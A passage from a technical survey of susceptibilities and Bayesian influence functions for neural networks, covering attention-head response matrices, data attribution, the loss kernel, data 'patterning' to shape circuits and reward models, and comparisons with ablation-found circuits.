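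The per-token estimates use four chains of 100 draws. If each step counts as a draw, a weight in a flat direction keeps about 85% of its displacement from one draw to the next, and the 400 draws give about as much information as 30 independent ones. Using more tokens does not remove this noise, because all the tokens share the same weight samples. Baker and colleagues say sampling quality is their method's main limitation.

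They also checked the averages for consistency by estimating each head's susceptibility to whole datasets, with 10% of the new data mixed in, and comparing the results with averages of the per-token values. The per-token averages should be ten times as large, and the fitted slope was 9.79, with a correlation of 0.958.

The method is expensive because each component needs its own chain. Computing susceptibilities for all 384 attention heads at one checkpoint cost about \$2,000 for Pythia-410M and \$5,000 for Pythia-1.4B.

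### Expression and suppression

If changes to a head's weights that raise the overall loss also tend to raise the loss on a particular token, the covariance is positive and the susceptibility is negative. The head then seems to help predict that token, which Baker and colleagues call expression. If the changes that raise the overall loss tend to make the token more likely, the susceptibility is positive and the head seems to lower the token's probability. They call this suppression.

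For example, an induction head should have a negative susceptibility for the second "cat" in a text that contains "the cat" twice. A head that favours other common words after "the" might have a positive susceptibility. In a document that repeats the phrase "Prior Art", the susceptibilities of some heads rose when the phrase appeared again, which Baker and colleagues interpret as suppression of the induction pattern.

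The same token can have a positive or negative susceptibility, depending on its context. In scientific papers, one first-layer head had positive susceptibilities for "to" as an English word and negative ones for "to" in the LaTeX command for an arrow. A second-layer head had positive susceptibilities for the slash in web addresses and negative ones for the slash in phrases such as "saving/committing".

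A positive susceptibility does not have to mean opposition, because the definition subtracts the average loss. Suppose that half of all tokens have the loss $u^2$ and the other half $v^2$, so that $L=\tfrac12(u^2+v^2)$, and treat each weight as a component. With perfect sampling and a flat prior, the estimator gives this response matrix:

| | Component $u$ | Component $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens with loss $u^2$ | $-0.75/t^2$ | $+0.75/t^2$ |
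| Tokens with loss $v^2$ | $+0.75/t^2$ | $-0.75/t^2$ |

The matrix sorts the tokens correctly, and its negative entries show which weight each kind depends on. Changing $u$ has no effect on tokens with the loss $v^2$, so their positive entry means only that their loss depends less on $u$ than the average token's does, not that $u$ suppresses them. Baker and colleagues say that subtracting each head's average over the tokens removes the effect of $L$, but here each column already averages zero, so the subtraction changes nothing.

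They also tested whether suppression means that a head directly lowers a token's output score. They compared each head's average susceptibility for a token with the average effect of its output weights on that token's score, and found almost no relationship. If heads with positive susceptibilities do suppress tokens, they must do so less directly, for example through later layers.

### Flat directions and higher derivatives

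Susceptibilities emphasise flat directions. For a minimum with positive Hessian eigenvalues $\mu_i$, Elliott and Murfet show that

$$\mathrm{Cov}[\phi,\psi]=\frac1t\sum_i\frac1{\mu_i}\,\frac{\partial\phi}{\partial w_i}\,\frac{\partial\psi}{\partial w_i}+O(t^{-2}),$$

with the $w_i$ measured along the eigenvectors. A direction contributes most if the two observables change along it and the average loss hardly does. In such a direction, the model can alter its prediction for one token at little cost elsewhere. To leading order, this agrees with the classical influence function, which requires inverting the Hessian. The covariance needs no inverse, so it still makes sense when some eigenvalues are zero.

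The leading term vanishes for the excess loss $K=L-L(w^*)$, because the gradient of $K$ is zero at a minimum. The next term is

$$\mathrm{Cov}[K,\ell_{xy}-L]=\frac1{2t^2}\left[\sum_i\Big(\frac{\partial_i^2\ell_{xy}}{\mu_i}-1\Big)-\sum_i\frac{\partial_i\ell_{xy}}{\mu_i}\sum_j\frac{T_{ijj}}{\mu_j}\right]+O(t^{-3}),$$

where $T$ contains the third derivatives of the loss. The sum without $T$ compares the curvature of the token's own loss with that of the average loss. It averages to zero over the data, and Elliott and Murfet say that it carries no information about which data depend on which directions. The sum with $T$ disappears when the loss is exactly quadratic. They conclude that the total loss then gives no structural signal at this order, and that the structure Baker and colleagues found is direct evidence of nonzero third derivatives.

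The two-weight example shows that this evidence is weaker than they suggest. Its loss is exactly quadratic, and the response of the total loss is zero for both kinds of token because the extra curvature in one weight cancels the missing curvature in the other. Yet the component observables separate the two kinds perfectly. A response matrix can therefore have structure simply because the second derivatives differ between tokens.

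Elliott and Murfet are right that the learning coefficient of a regular model does not respond to the data, since it is always $d/2$. But $\phi_C$ still measures the loss on the original data as the posterior shifts, so its average can change even when the learning coefficient does not.

### Sixteen attention heads

Baker and colleagues studied the three-million-weight language model whose training stages Hoogland and colleagues had mapped. The model has two layers with eight attention heads each. The probe datasets included computer code, scientific papers, patents, court opinions, company emails and mathematics problems. Baker and colleagues sampled 20,000 tokens from each dataset and applied principal component analysis to each layer's response matrix to find the combinations of heads that account for most of the variation between tokens.

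| Principal component | Share of variance, first layer | Share of variance, second layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.34% | 99.14% |
| 2 | 1.83% | 0.39% |
| 3 | 0.73% | 0.11% |

All heads contribute to the first component with the same sign. The component is positive for word endings, induction patterns and closing brackets, and negative for spaces and the starts of words. Baker and colleagues suggest it reflects learning to divide text into words.

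The induction circuit appears in component 2, where the two previous-token heads, the current-token head and the two induction heads all have positive weights and the other eleven heads have negative weights. If the signs were random, they would match the circuit exactly in both layers about once in 16,000 tries. The circuit's heads stood out in the same way in three further models trained from different random seeds. In the data, component 2 contrasts word endings with induction patterns. Component 3 seems to involve matching brackets, but the correspondence is looser.

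The agreement between seeds is valuable because it tests more than the choice of tokens. Baker and colleagues also repeated the analysis on ten fresh samples of tokens and got stable results, but that does not test the noise from the weight samples. They also analysed susceptibilities to whole datasets over training. The first component's share fell to 85.78%. The second component, with a share of 10.76%, again separated the induction heads from the other heads in their layer.

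The large first component means that heads respond almost identically to most tokens. In the second layer, differences between heads account for less than 1% of the variance. The component that isolates the induction heads makes up about 45% of that share, so it is prominent only after one removes the common response.

Some of the common response may come from the definition of the susceptibility. In the estimator, the average of $f_{xy}$ over the chain that moves all the weights is the same for every head. This shared average raises every head's susceptibility for any token whose loss rises more than average when the whole network is perturbed. The last piece of "wavelength" is easy to predict from the pieces before it, so its loss can rise a lot, and its susceptibility is among the largest positive values in several heads. If the shared average dominates, the first component mainly measures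 how fragile each token's prediction is, and it would be misleading to say that every head suppresses the ending of "wavelength". Correlating the first component with the shared average would test this.

### Modes of the data distribution

Baker and colleagues expect structure in the network to mirror structure in the data. To make this precise, they use a theory by Chen and Murfet that treats the probabilities $q(y\mid x)$ as a matrix, with a row for each context and a column for each possible next token. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into modes, each pairing a pattern of contexts with a pattern of continuations.

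For example, suppose that there are two equally common kinds of context that end in a full stop. After one kind, a capitalised word follows 90% of the time and a new line 10% of the time, and after the other kind the numbers are reversed:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}.$$

The decomposition gives a uniform mode, $(1,1)$, which contains the average frequencies, and a contrast mode, $(1,-1)$, which distinguishes the two kinds of context. Their singular values are in the ratio 1 to 0.8. If both continuations were equally likely after every full stop, the contrast mode would have a singular value of zero.

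Susceptibilities are linear in the change to the data, so one can write the response to a single token as a combination of responses to pairs of modes:

$$\chi_{xy}=\sum_{\alpha,\beta}s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)\,\chi_{\alpha\beta}-\bar\chi .$$

Here $\alpha$ indexes the context patterns and $\beta$ the continuation patterns. The coefficient $s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)$ depends only on the data and measures how much the pair $(\alpha, \beta)$ accounts for $y$ following $x$. The vector $\chi_{\alpha\beta}$ is how the network's components respond to that pair, and $\bar\chi$ makes the average over the data zero. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons have similar coefficients, so their response vectors should be similar. If the network has not learned to distinguish two patterns, tokens that differ only in those patterns should also have similar response vectors.

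Nobody can compute the modes of natural text, because that would require the true probability of every continuation. The formula is a change of basis, and an equivalent one holds for any other complete set of patterns. It therefore does not imply that tokens will form separate groups or that each group will correspond to one mode, which are hypotheses about real text and trained networks.

Elliott and Murfet describe a theoretical result for noisy Turing machines whose parts are known exactly: a controller and two subroutines that handle different classes of symbol. The blocks of the response matrix that link a subroutine to the other subroutine's symbols have rank at most two, so the division into parts is visible in the matrix.

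### Groups of tokens with similar responses

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, searched for groups of tokens in Pythia-14M. They computed response vectors for 780,000 tokens, 60,000 from each of 13 parts of the Pile. They rescaled each head's values, then subtracted each token's average over the heads to remove the response the heads share, which would otherwise dominate the distances between vectors.

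They then linked each token to its nearest neighbours and looked for groups with low conductance:

$$\text{conductance}(S)=\frac{\text{total weight of links that leave }S}{\text{total weight of links at all members of }S},$$

where links inside the group count once for each end. At a conductance of 0.1, a tenth of the weight leads outside. To find candidate groups, they adapted PageRank, which follows random links and repeatedly returns to a starting token. Such a walk spends most of its time inside the starting token's group if few links lead out.

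The search produced 510 clusters, which Gordon and colleagues describe as interpretable. One contains "True" and "False", another contains words such as "thus" and "therefore", and a third contains commas in lists of email addresses. Many clusters consist of a single token in different contexts, such as the exponent 2, and sorting tokens alphabetically could find some of these. Clusters that divide a token by its role are better evidence. Asterisks used for multiplication and for emphasis fall into separate clusters, as do full stops used as decimal points and at the ends of sentences.

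Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, which represent a network's activations as combinations of a few features at a time. In Pythia-70M, half of the clusters matched a feature. Sparse autoencoders use activations rather than weight changes, so the overlap makes it less likely that those clusters are artifacts of the sampler. The strength of this evidence depends on how often an arbitrary group of similar tokens would match a feature.

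The clusters also stayed coherent in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights, so they are not limited to one very small network. However, these models all learned from the same text, so we would expect them to respond to the same patterns under the theory of modes.

### Responses during training

If the groups reflect learned structure, they should be weak early in training and become clearer later. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) tested this in the three-million-weight model in *Embryology of a Language Model*. At step 900, the model's response vectors hardly separated different kinds of token, and the first principal component accounted for 98.81% of the variance. The average responses to word starts, word endings and other patterns changed rapidly between steps 900 and 9,000. By the end of training, the first component's share had fallen to 95.19%. The remaining variance, which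 distinguishes the heads, had grown about fourfold as a share of the total, from 1.19% to 4.81%.

Wang and colleagues visualised the vectors with UMAP, an algorithm that arranges high-dimensional points in two or three dimensions, keeping neighbours together where possible. The tokens formed a long, thin body that extended along the first component. The body thickened as the induction circuit formed and induction patterns separated from the rest. Some spaces and line breaks moved away from the body and formed a "spacing fin", which the researchers attribute to a previously unknown structure for counting spaces. Models trained from three other seeds developed a similar shape.

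UMAP can distort the distances between groups and make sparse regions look as dense as crowded ones. Wang and colleagues therefore restricted their claims to large-scale features and checked them against the average response to each pattern. These averages confirm that the network develops different responses to different kinds of token. The fin shows that some spacing tokens have distinctive responses, but it does not show that any head counts them.

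### Data with a physical parameter

Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, studied distributions that already have a physical parameter to vary, which is less artificial than mixing two kinds of text. They trained a transformer with 15 million weights on 16-by-16 grids in which each site is occupied with probability $h$. They kept only the grids that percolate, meaning a connected path of occupied sites runs from bottom to top. The transformer predicts the sites one at a time, and its training data covered $h$ from 0.35 to 0.6.

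For a grid $x$ with $N(x)$ occupied sites, the derivative of $\log q_h(x)$ with respect to $h$ is $N(x)$ minus its average, divided by $h(1-h)$. The susceptibility is therefore a covariance over weights that contains a covariance over grids:

$$\chi(h)=-\frac{1}{h(1-h)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_w\Big[\phi(w),\;\mathrm{Cov}_x\big[N(x),\ell(x,w)\big]\Big].$$

The observable $\phi$ was the whole network's loss on grids with parameter $h$, not the excess loss of one component. Early in training, the susceptibility was negative for $h$ below about 0.475, the middle of the training range, and positive above it. It then shrank towards zero for all $h$. Hitchcock and colleagues attribute this to the network becoming calibrated across the range, an effect that is not specific to percolation.

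To isolate percolation, they counted only the loss on critical sites, which must be occupied for a path to exist given the sites the transformer has already processed. This susceptibility was positive throughout and largest at small $h$. They concluded that sparser grids make percolation easier to learn, and tested the prediction by retraining. Networks trained on more of the sparse grids learned to generate tall connected clusters sooner, and those trained on more of the dense grids learned later. One could have guessed this result, since a sparse grid offers fewer alternative paths and so probably has more critical sites. Retraining is still a stronger test than interpreting a pattern after the fact, because the prediction could have failed.

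If a physical system has no natural parameter, one can be introduced by choosing a measurable property $\psi(x)$ and giving each state $x$ an extra weight of $e^{h\psi(x)}$, where $h$ is the new parameter. This method was used with a transformer that predicts the motion of colliding particles under gravity. One susceptibility changed sign at about the point in training when the network became able to resolve collisions.

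## Predicting and choosing the effect of training data

Hitchcock and colleagues used a susceptibility to predict which grids would help a network learn percolation, then checked the prediction by retraining. People who train models often also want to predict how the loss on a test question would change if they gave a single training example more weight or removed it. Influence functions estimate this change without retraining. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied them to deep learning in 2017.

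### The classical influence function

Give each training example an importance $\rho_i$, normally 1, and suppose that training minimises $\sum_i\rho_i\ell_i(\theta)$. At the minimum, the gradient is zero:

$$\sum_i\rho_i\nabla\ell_i(\theta)=0.$$

Raising $\rho_k$ slightly adds a little of $\nabla\ell_k$ to this sum, so the weights must move to cancel it. Differentiating the condition with respect to $\rho_k$, with $H$ for the Hessian of the average loss over $n$ examples, gives

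$$\nabla\ell_k+nH\,\frac{d\theta}{d\rho_k}=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\rho_k}=-\frac1n H^{-1}\nabla\ell_k.$$

By the chain rule, an observable $\phi$, such as the loss on a test question, changes at the rate

$$\mathrm{IF}(k,\phi)=-\frac1n\,\nabla\phi^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_k.$$

If $\phi$ is a test loss, a negative influence means that the example helps.

For example, a model with one weight $w$ and loss $\tfrac12(w-x)^2$ is fit to five measurements, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. The best $w$ is their mean, 4. The Hessian is 1 and the gradient for the last measurement is $-6$, so its influence on $w$ is $6/5 = 1.2$. The formula therefore predicts that removing this measurement lowers the estimate to 2.8, while the true mean of the other four is 2.5. The error shrinks as each example becomes a smaller part of the data.

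### Degenerate directions and damping

The inverse Hessian divides the gradient's component along each eigenvector by the eigenvalue, which is impossible when the eigenvalue is zero. This is more than a computational problem, because the minimum's sensitivity to the extra data can itself be infinite. For example, if the average loss is $w^4$ and the extra data add a linear term $hgw$, the minimum moves to $-(hg/4)^{1/3}$, and the derivative of this with respect to $h$ is infinite at $h=0$.

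The usual remedy is damping, which replaces $H$ with $H+\delta I$. This is equivalent to adding a penalty of $\tfrac12\delta\|\theta-\theta^*\|^2$ that holds the weights near their trained values. But the choice of $\delta$ can decide which examples look influential. In an invented case, a test loss has a gradient of 1 along a steep direction with curvature 1 and along a flat one with curvature 0.0001. Training example A has a gradient of 1 along the steep direction only, and example B has a gradient of 0.01 along the flat direction only. Leaving out the common factor $-1/n$, their influences are:

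| Damping $\delta$ | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 9.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.10 |

Without damping, B matters a hundred times as much as A, but at $\delta=0.1$ it matters about a ninth as much as A. Language models have a long tail of small eigenvalues, so the choice of damping affects many directions.

### Influence as a covariance

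Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the inverse by asking how the posterior average of $\phi$ responds, instead of its value at a single optimum. By the identity behind susceptibilities, the answer at $\beta=1$ is a covariance over nearby weights:

$$\mathrm{BIF}(k,\phi)=\frac{\partial\langle\phi\rangle}{\partial\rho_k}=-\mathrm{Cov}[\phi,\ell_k].$$

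The covariance differs from a per-example susceptibility only in scale and in using $\ell_k$ without subtracting the average loss. Running SGLD around the trained weights and recording the losses on all training and test examples at every draw gives an estimate of it.

The leading-order agreement between susceptibilities and classical influence extends to damping. For a quadratic loss, the local posterior is Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma=(tH+\gamma I)^{-1}$, with $t=n\beta$ and the localising strength $\gamma$ as before. If both losses are roughly linear over the sampled region, then

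$$\mathrm{Cov}[\phi,\ell_k]\approx\nabla\phi^\top\Sigma\,\nabla\ell_k=\frac1t\,\nabla\phi^\top\Big(H+\frac\gamma t I\Big)^{-1}\nabla\ell_k.$$

At $\beta=1$, this is minus the damped influence function with $\delta=\gamma/t$. The next term in the expansion is $\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}(H_\phi\Sigma H_k\Sigma)$, where $H_\phi$ and $H_k$ are the Hessians of $\phi$ and $\ell_k$. This term is smaller than the previous one by a factor of order $1/t$, and it is large when the two losses curve along the same directions. Kreer and colleagues treat the posterior as Gaussian here, which omits a contribution of the same order from the third derivatives of the loss.

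The covariance stays finite for the loss $w^4$. With a flat prior, the variance of $w$ is about $0.34/\sqrt t$, so the average weight responds to the slope $hgw$ at a rate of $-0.34\,g\sqrt t$. That is about $-1.9g$ at $t=30$ and $-91g$ at $t=72{,}000$. The Bayesian version gives a value where the classical formula gives none, but that value depends on the sampler's settings, just as a damped influence depends on $\delta$. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a rigorous way to choose $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

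### Tests by retraining

Their main test used ResNet-9, an image classifier with about two million weights, on CIFAR-10. They retrained it on many random subsets of the data and recorded its loss on a fixed set of test images. For each attribution method, they then computed the linear datamodelling score, which is the correlation between these losses and the ones the method predicted.

The strongest competitor was EK-FAC, which keeps the eigenvectors of K-FAC but re-estimates the eigenvalues. Across five runs with different random seeds, the Bayesian method scored slightly higher than EK-FAC on small sets of training examples and slightly lower on large ones, where the difference was within the margin of error. Both beat TRAK, which compares gradients after projecting them onto fewer dimensions, and GradSim, which takes the dot product of the two gradients. Since GradSim is the influence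 function without the inverse Hessian, its lower score suggests that even an approximate correction for curvature helps.

EK-FAC was about five times faster on this small network. It also predicted the results of retraining more accurately in a fine-tuning test on Pythia-14M. Kreer and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of sampling parameters near those of a trained language model.

The two methods scale differently. EK-FAC has to estimate and decompose its matrices before it can score anything, which takes time proportional to the cube of each layer's width. The Bayesian method skips that step but runs every training and test example through the network at every draw. Kreer and colleagues measured the influence of 400 text sequences on 18 prompts with known completions, using 2,000 draws on Pythia models of increasing size. For the largest models, the Bayesian method was about a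 hundred times faster than EK-FAC and used the same amount of GPU memory. The task favored the Bayesian method because every token of a completion counted as a separate query and EK-FAC's initial computation was spread over only a few prompts.

Retraining the larger models would have taken too much compute, so this comparison covers only speed. The Bayesian method was less accurate on the one language model where accuracy was tested. The evidence from larger models is qualitative. In Pythia-2.8B, the losses on related tokens, such as "She" and the French "elle" or "3" and "three", rose and fell together.

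### A map of the data from shared losses

An influence function connects a training example to a test question, but the covariance of two losses makes sense for any two inputs. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, compute it for every pair in a dataset:

$$K(z,z')=\mathrm{Cov}[\ell(z),\ell(z')].$$

Two inputs score highly if the same weight changes make the model worse at both. Dividing the score by the standard deviations gives a correlation $R$, and UMAP then maps the inputs using $1-R$ as the distance between them.

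They first tested the kernel on a case with a theoretical prediction. Suppose the losses on one task depend only on weights $w_A$ and the losses on another only on $w_B$. The total loss is then $L_A(w_A)+L_B(w_B)$, so the posterior is a product of a distribution over $w_A$ and one over $w_B$, and the covariance between the tasks is zero.

Adam and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to perfect accuracy on addition and division modulo 97. Among 10,000 inputs, covariances between inputs from different tasks were close to zero, while those between inputs from the same task were much larger. The map showed one cluster for each task and a small third cluster for divisions of zero, whose answer is always zero.

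This test is fairly easy because the two tasks used separate vocabularies, so their inputs had separate embedding weights whatever the rest of the network did. A covariance of zero also doesn't imply separate weights. If half the examples have the loss $(u+v)^2$ and half have $(u-v)^2$, both losses depend on both weights, but the average loss is $u^2+v^2$, so $u+v$ and $u-v$ are independent under the posterior and the covariance is zero. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that mechanisms may separate only after a change of coordinates.

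They then applied the kernel to Inception-v1, an image classifier, using 10,000 ImageNet photographs. Images with highly correlated losses often shared a texture, shape, colour or subject. The map divided animals from objects, with fruit and vegetables in between, and the animals formed regions for dogs, primates, birds and insects. These regions followed WordNet, the hierarchy of concepts from which ImageNet takes its labels. The algorithm ignored links between images with the same label, so similarity within classes does not by itself explain the larger groups.

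The map had no coherent structure at initialisation. Early in training it separated animals from objects, and finer groups such as dogs appeared later. Activations in image models also group related categories, and Adam and colleagues leave open how the two groupings are related. They suggest using the kernel to detect anomalous inputs, which the model treats unlike any others.

### Running the calculation backwards

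A response matrix predicts how a network's observables shift when the data change. One can also choose a desired shift and solve for the data that would produce it. Wang and Murfet (2026) call this inverse problem *patterning* and present it as the counterpart of interpretability.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network has two components, A and B, and its training data consist of code and stories. The entries below show how much each component's observable rises per unit increase in the importance of each dataset:

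| | Code | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Component A | 4 | 2 |
| Component B | 1 | 3 |

To raise A's observable by 1 and leave B's unchanged, the changes in importance for code ($c$) and stories ($s$) must satisfy $4c+2s=1$ and $c+3s=0$. The solution is $c=0.3$ and $s=-0.1$, which means 30% more weight on code and 10% less on stories. Increasing the weight on code alone would also raise B's observable.

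Now suppose B responds almost like A, with entries of 3.9 and 2.1. The solution becomes $c=3.5$ and $s=-6.5$, which would give the stories a negative importance. An error of 0.1 in each of B's entries could make the two rows identical, and then no change in the data would separate the components. Attention heads often have this problem because they respond almost identically to most tokens.

With more datasets than observables, many changes give the desired result. The pseudo-inverse picks the smallest one:

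$$dh=\chi^\dagger d\mu,\qquad \chi^\dagger=\chi^\top(\chi\chi^\top)^{-1},$$

where $d\mu$ is the desired shift, $dh$ the change in the data, and $\chi$ has independent rows. If A were the only component of interest, the smallest change that raises its observable by 1 would be $c=0.2$ and $s=0.1$, in proportion to its two responses. In practice, every token or training example can count as its own dataset.

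### Blocking or speeding up the induction circuit

Wang and Murfet first tried this on the three-million-weight language model whose induction circuit stood out in the second principal component of its response matrix. When the target lies along one principal component, the pseudo-inverse returns the data pattern that corresponds to that component. They therefore scored each training token on the second component and used the score to adjust the token's importance in the loss. They gave tokens typical of induction an importance of 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four models for each setting.

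At an importance of zero, induction heads almost never formed. At 2 and 4, they formed sooner and matched repeated text more strongly. Models with ordinary training usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while models with an importance of 4 often had three. The intervention was not perfectly selective, since removing the induction tokens also changed how the heads responded to word endings, numbers and opening brackets.

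The result confirms that these tokens drive the formation of the circuit, but one would expect a model to learn induction poorly if its loss gives little weight to predicting repeated text. A simple search for repeated phrases might find many of the same tokens. None of the four settings used such a search, so the experiment does not show what the susceptibilities add beyond it.

In two other trials, Wang and Murfet edited the data by hand. Replacing long runs of spaces with single spaces broke up the "spacing fin" in the UMAP picture of this model. Inserting long runs of closing braces produced a similar fin for braces.

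### Choosing between two rules that fit the data

Another experiment uses networks that can fit the same data in two ways. The task, from earlier work by Li and colleagues, is to decide whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. The training data leave out strings such as "())(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not correctly nested. A network can therefore fit every training example either by checking the nesting or by checking that the two counts are equal. Its accuracy on the excluded strings shows which rule it learned, since only the nesting rule rejects them.

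Wang and Murfet wanted to control the outcome through the learning coefficient, because the free-energy formula favours the lower coefficient when two solutions have equal loss. Their response matrix has one row for each rule, $\chi^N$ for nesting and $\chi^{C}$ for counting, and one column for each training string. To favour nesting, the target is $(-\epsilon,+\epsilon)$. If the two rows have the same length, the pseudo-inverse gives

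$$dh=\frac{\epsilon}{a-b}\,\big(\chi^{C}-\chi^N\big),$$

where $a$ is the squared length of each row and $b$ is their dot product. (The paper also assumes that the rows are perpendicular, but equal length is enough.) A string should therefore gain importance if it makes counting more complex than it makes nesting.

Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 trained models, looked for strings with a large gap between the rows, and found two recognisable types. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for an extra pair of closing brackets at the end, and should favour counting. "Almost equal" strings have one extra pair of brackets of either kind, have more closing than opening brackets for much of their length, and should favour nesting. Wang and Murfet then generated more strings of each type, measured how these strings changed the estimated learning coefficients of 15 existing models,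 and trained 100 new models on each dataset.

| Training data | Intended effect | Estimated learning coefficient | Mean accuracy on excluded strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" | more counting | rises for nesting, hardly changes for counting | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" | more nesting | falls for both, most for nesting | 0.497 |

Both interventions pushed training in the intended direction, and the first eliminated the nesting rule altogether. The linear prediction of how they would work was correct only for the first. The second intervention's "almost equal" strings were supposed to make counting more complex, but they made nesting simpler instead. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change was too large for a linear approximation.

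If both rules fit every string with zero loss, changing the importance of strings by factors between one half and two cannot change the true learning coefficient. The total loss stays between half and twice its old value at every weight setting, so the volume law keeps the same exponent. The change can still affect an estimate of the coefficient at a finite temperature, as well as the constant in the volume law, which also affects the posterior. The experiment is good evidence that the measured susceptibilities identify useful strings, but weaker evidence that the learning coefficient itself explains why they work.

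### Correcting a reward model

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, applied the method to a practical problem. A reward model gives each answer $y$ to a prompt a score $r(y)$, and developers use the scores to train chatbots. It learns from pairs in which someone preferred one answer, with the probability of that preference modelled as

$$p=\frac1{1+e^{-(r(y^+)-r(y^-))}},$$

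where $y^+$ is the preferred answer and $y^-$ the rejected one. Such models tend to favour long, heavily formatted answers even when they are wrong.

Wang and colleagues trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B, which has nine billion weights, on 74,508 preference pairs. To measure its bias they used RM-Bench, which pairs correct and incorrect answers in different styles. In the Easy split the correct answer has the longer or richer style, in the Normal split the styles match, and in the Hard split the incorrect answer has the richer style. The observables were the losses on these three splits, and the target was to raise the Easy loss by 2 and lower the Normal and Hard losses by 1 and 2, in arbitrary units. Each pair then received the importance

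$$\rho_j=1+\alpha\,(\chi^\dagger d\mu)_j,$$

with a strength of $\alpha=250$. About 5% of pairs came out negative. For these, Wang and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers and used the absolute value. They then trained the model again from the start. A finer target used 15 losses, one for each split in each of five kinds of task. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five seeds.

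| | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 77.4 |
| Target with 3 losses | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 76.0 |
| Target with 15 losses | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 73.1 |

The three-loss target narrowed the accuracy gap between Easy and Hard from 45 points to 17, but Easy accuracy fell by as much as Hard accuracy rose. Accuracy on the Normal split, where style doesn't help, dropped slightly. Retraining therefore reduced the model's preference for style without making it better at judging content.

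The average also hides large differences between tasks. The gap disappeared for chat but stayed at about 44 points for code. For safety questions that deserve an answer, the bias reversed, and Easy accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced much of this fall to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the preferred one was at least twice as long. Resetting the importance of these pairs from an average of 0.27 to 1 and retraining reduced the fall from 44 points to 13 and left the Hard gain intact. An advantage of working on the data is that one can look up which examples caused a side effect and test the explanation. The 15-loss target avoided such a large fall by itself, but it lowered the score on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, by 4.3 points.

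Setting the importances from answer length alone overcorrected, leaving accuracy higher on Hard than on Easy, and did more damage on RewardBench 2 than the importances that gained 14.2 points on Hard. SteerRM, which suppresses formatting features inside the model while it runs, has a best published gain on Hard of 10.3 points, or 13.2 when the features were chosen using RM-Bench itself. Those figures come from other reward models, and SteerRM needs no retraining.

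The importances computed on the 9B model also worked on other sizes of Gemma 2, with gains on Hard of 16.0 points for the 2B model and 13.6 for the 27B model. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gain was only 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6. The importances therefore seem to depend on the model family as well as the data.

The linear formula was not valid as a quantitative prediction at this strength. The sampler used $n\beta=300$, so $\alpha\beta$ was about 1, and the formula predicted changes of roughly $+2$, $-1$ and $-2$ in the three losses. These changes are as large as the losses themselves, since a model that guesses has a loss of 0.69. The target also included a lower Normal loss, but Normal accuracy did not improve. Wang and colleagues claim only that the formula gives a useful direction. They chose the target and strength by trial using both benchmarks, so neither benchmark is an independent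 test of the result.

Estimating the response matrix took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 GPUs, and every new target requires another training run. Since the Bayesian and classical influence functions agree to leading order, the importances could instead be computed with EK-FAC. Retraining with those importances would show whether sampling the posterior is worth the compute.

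## Whether geometry agrees with circuits found by intervention

Most experiments so far compare one geometric measurement with another, or with a network's behaviour. A stricter test compares geometric measurements with a circuit that researchers found by intervening on the network. If geometry reflects mechanism, the components whose weights the loss constrains most tightly should be the ones whose removal does the most damage, and the geometry and the circuit should change at the same points in training. The forum post *When Does the Local Learning Coefficient Track Circuit Formation?* describes the hope for "a magic, noise-tolerant number" that shows when a model has formed a circuit.

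Wang and colleagues studied a language model with 16 attention heads and found that heads with similar LLC curves had similar functions. Ji and colleagues made the comparison at all 154 checkpoints of Pythia-1B, a much larger pretrained model.

### A circuit for matching brackets

The task was to close nested brackets. After "( [ ]", for example, the only correct closing bracket is ")". The strings contained four types of bracket, nested up to 16 deep. An ideal program would keep a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top and removing it when its partner arrives, so the researchers knew in advance which quantities a network might compute. Pythia-1B's top prediction was correct 59.5% of the time when a closing bracket came next. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually also allowed. It ranked the correct closing bracket above the other three 86% of the time.

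Ji and colleagues identified the circuit by intervention, without using geometry. They ablated each of the 144 components, then restored components to an ablated network until it recovered 80% of its original preference for the correct closing bracket over an incorrect one. After further tests they settled on 26 components. The first layer's MLP and eight heads encode the current token, and five MLPs and three heads in the next layers update the stack. Five later heads read which type of bracket is needed, one MLP converts this into a closing bracket, and the last three MLPs adjust the final prediction.

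As a check on the circuit, the 24 directions in the residual stream that encode the stack were removed from the outputs of the eight components that update it. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing 24 random directions left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%.

### Why a weight change is also an activation change

The rest of a network depends on a component only through its output. If a change to the component's weights alters its output on input $x$ by $\Delta o(x)$, adding $\Delta o(x)$ to the unchanged component's output gives exactly the same predictions. Every weight change is therefore equivalent to an intervention on activations, but some interventions on activations can't be reproduced by any setting of the weights. Zero-ablation is equivalent to setting all the component's output weights to zero, which is a long way from their trained values.

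A component with a single weight shows what the two tests share. Let its input be $x$ and its output $wx$, and let $s$ be the curvature of the KL divergence with respect to that output. To second order,

$$K_{\text{move}}=\tfrac12\,s\,x^2\,\delta^2,\qquad K_{\text{ablate}}=\tfrac12\,s\,x^2\,w^2,$$

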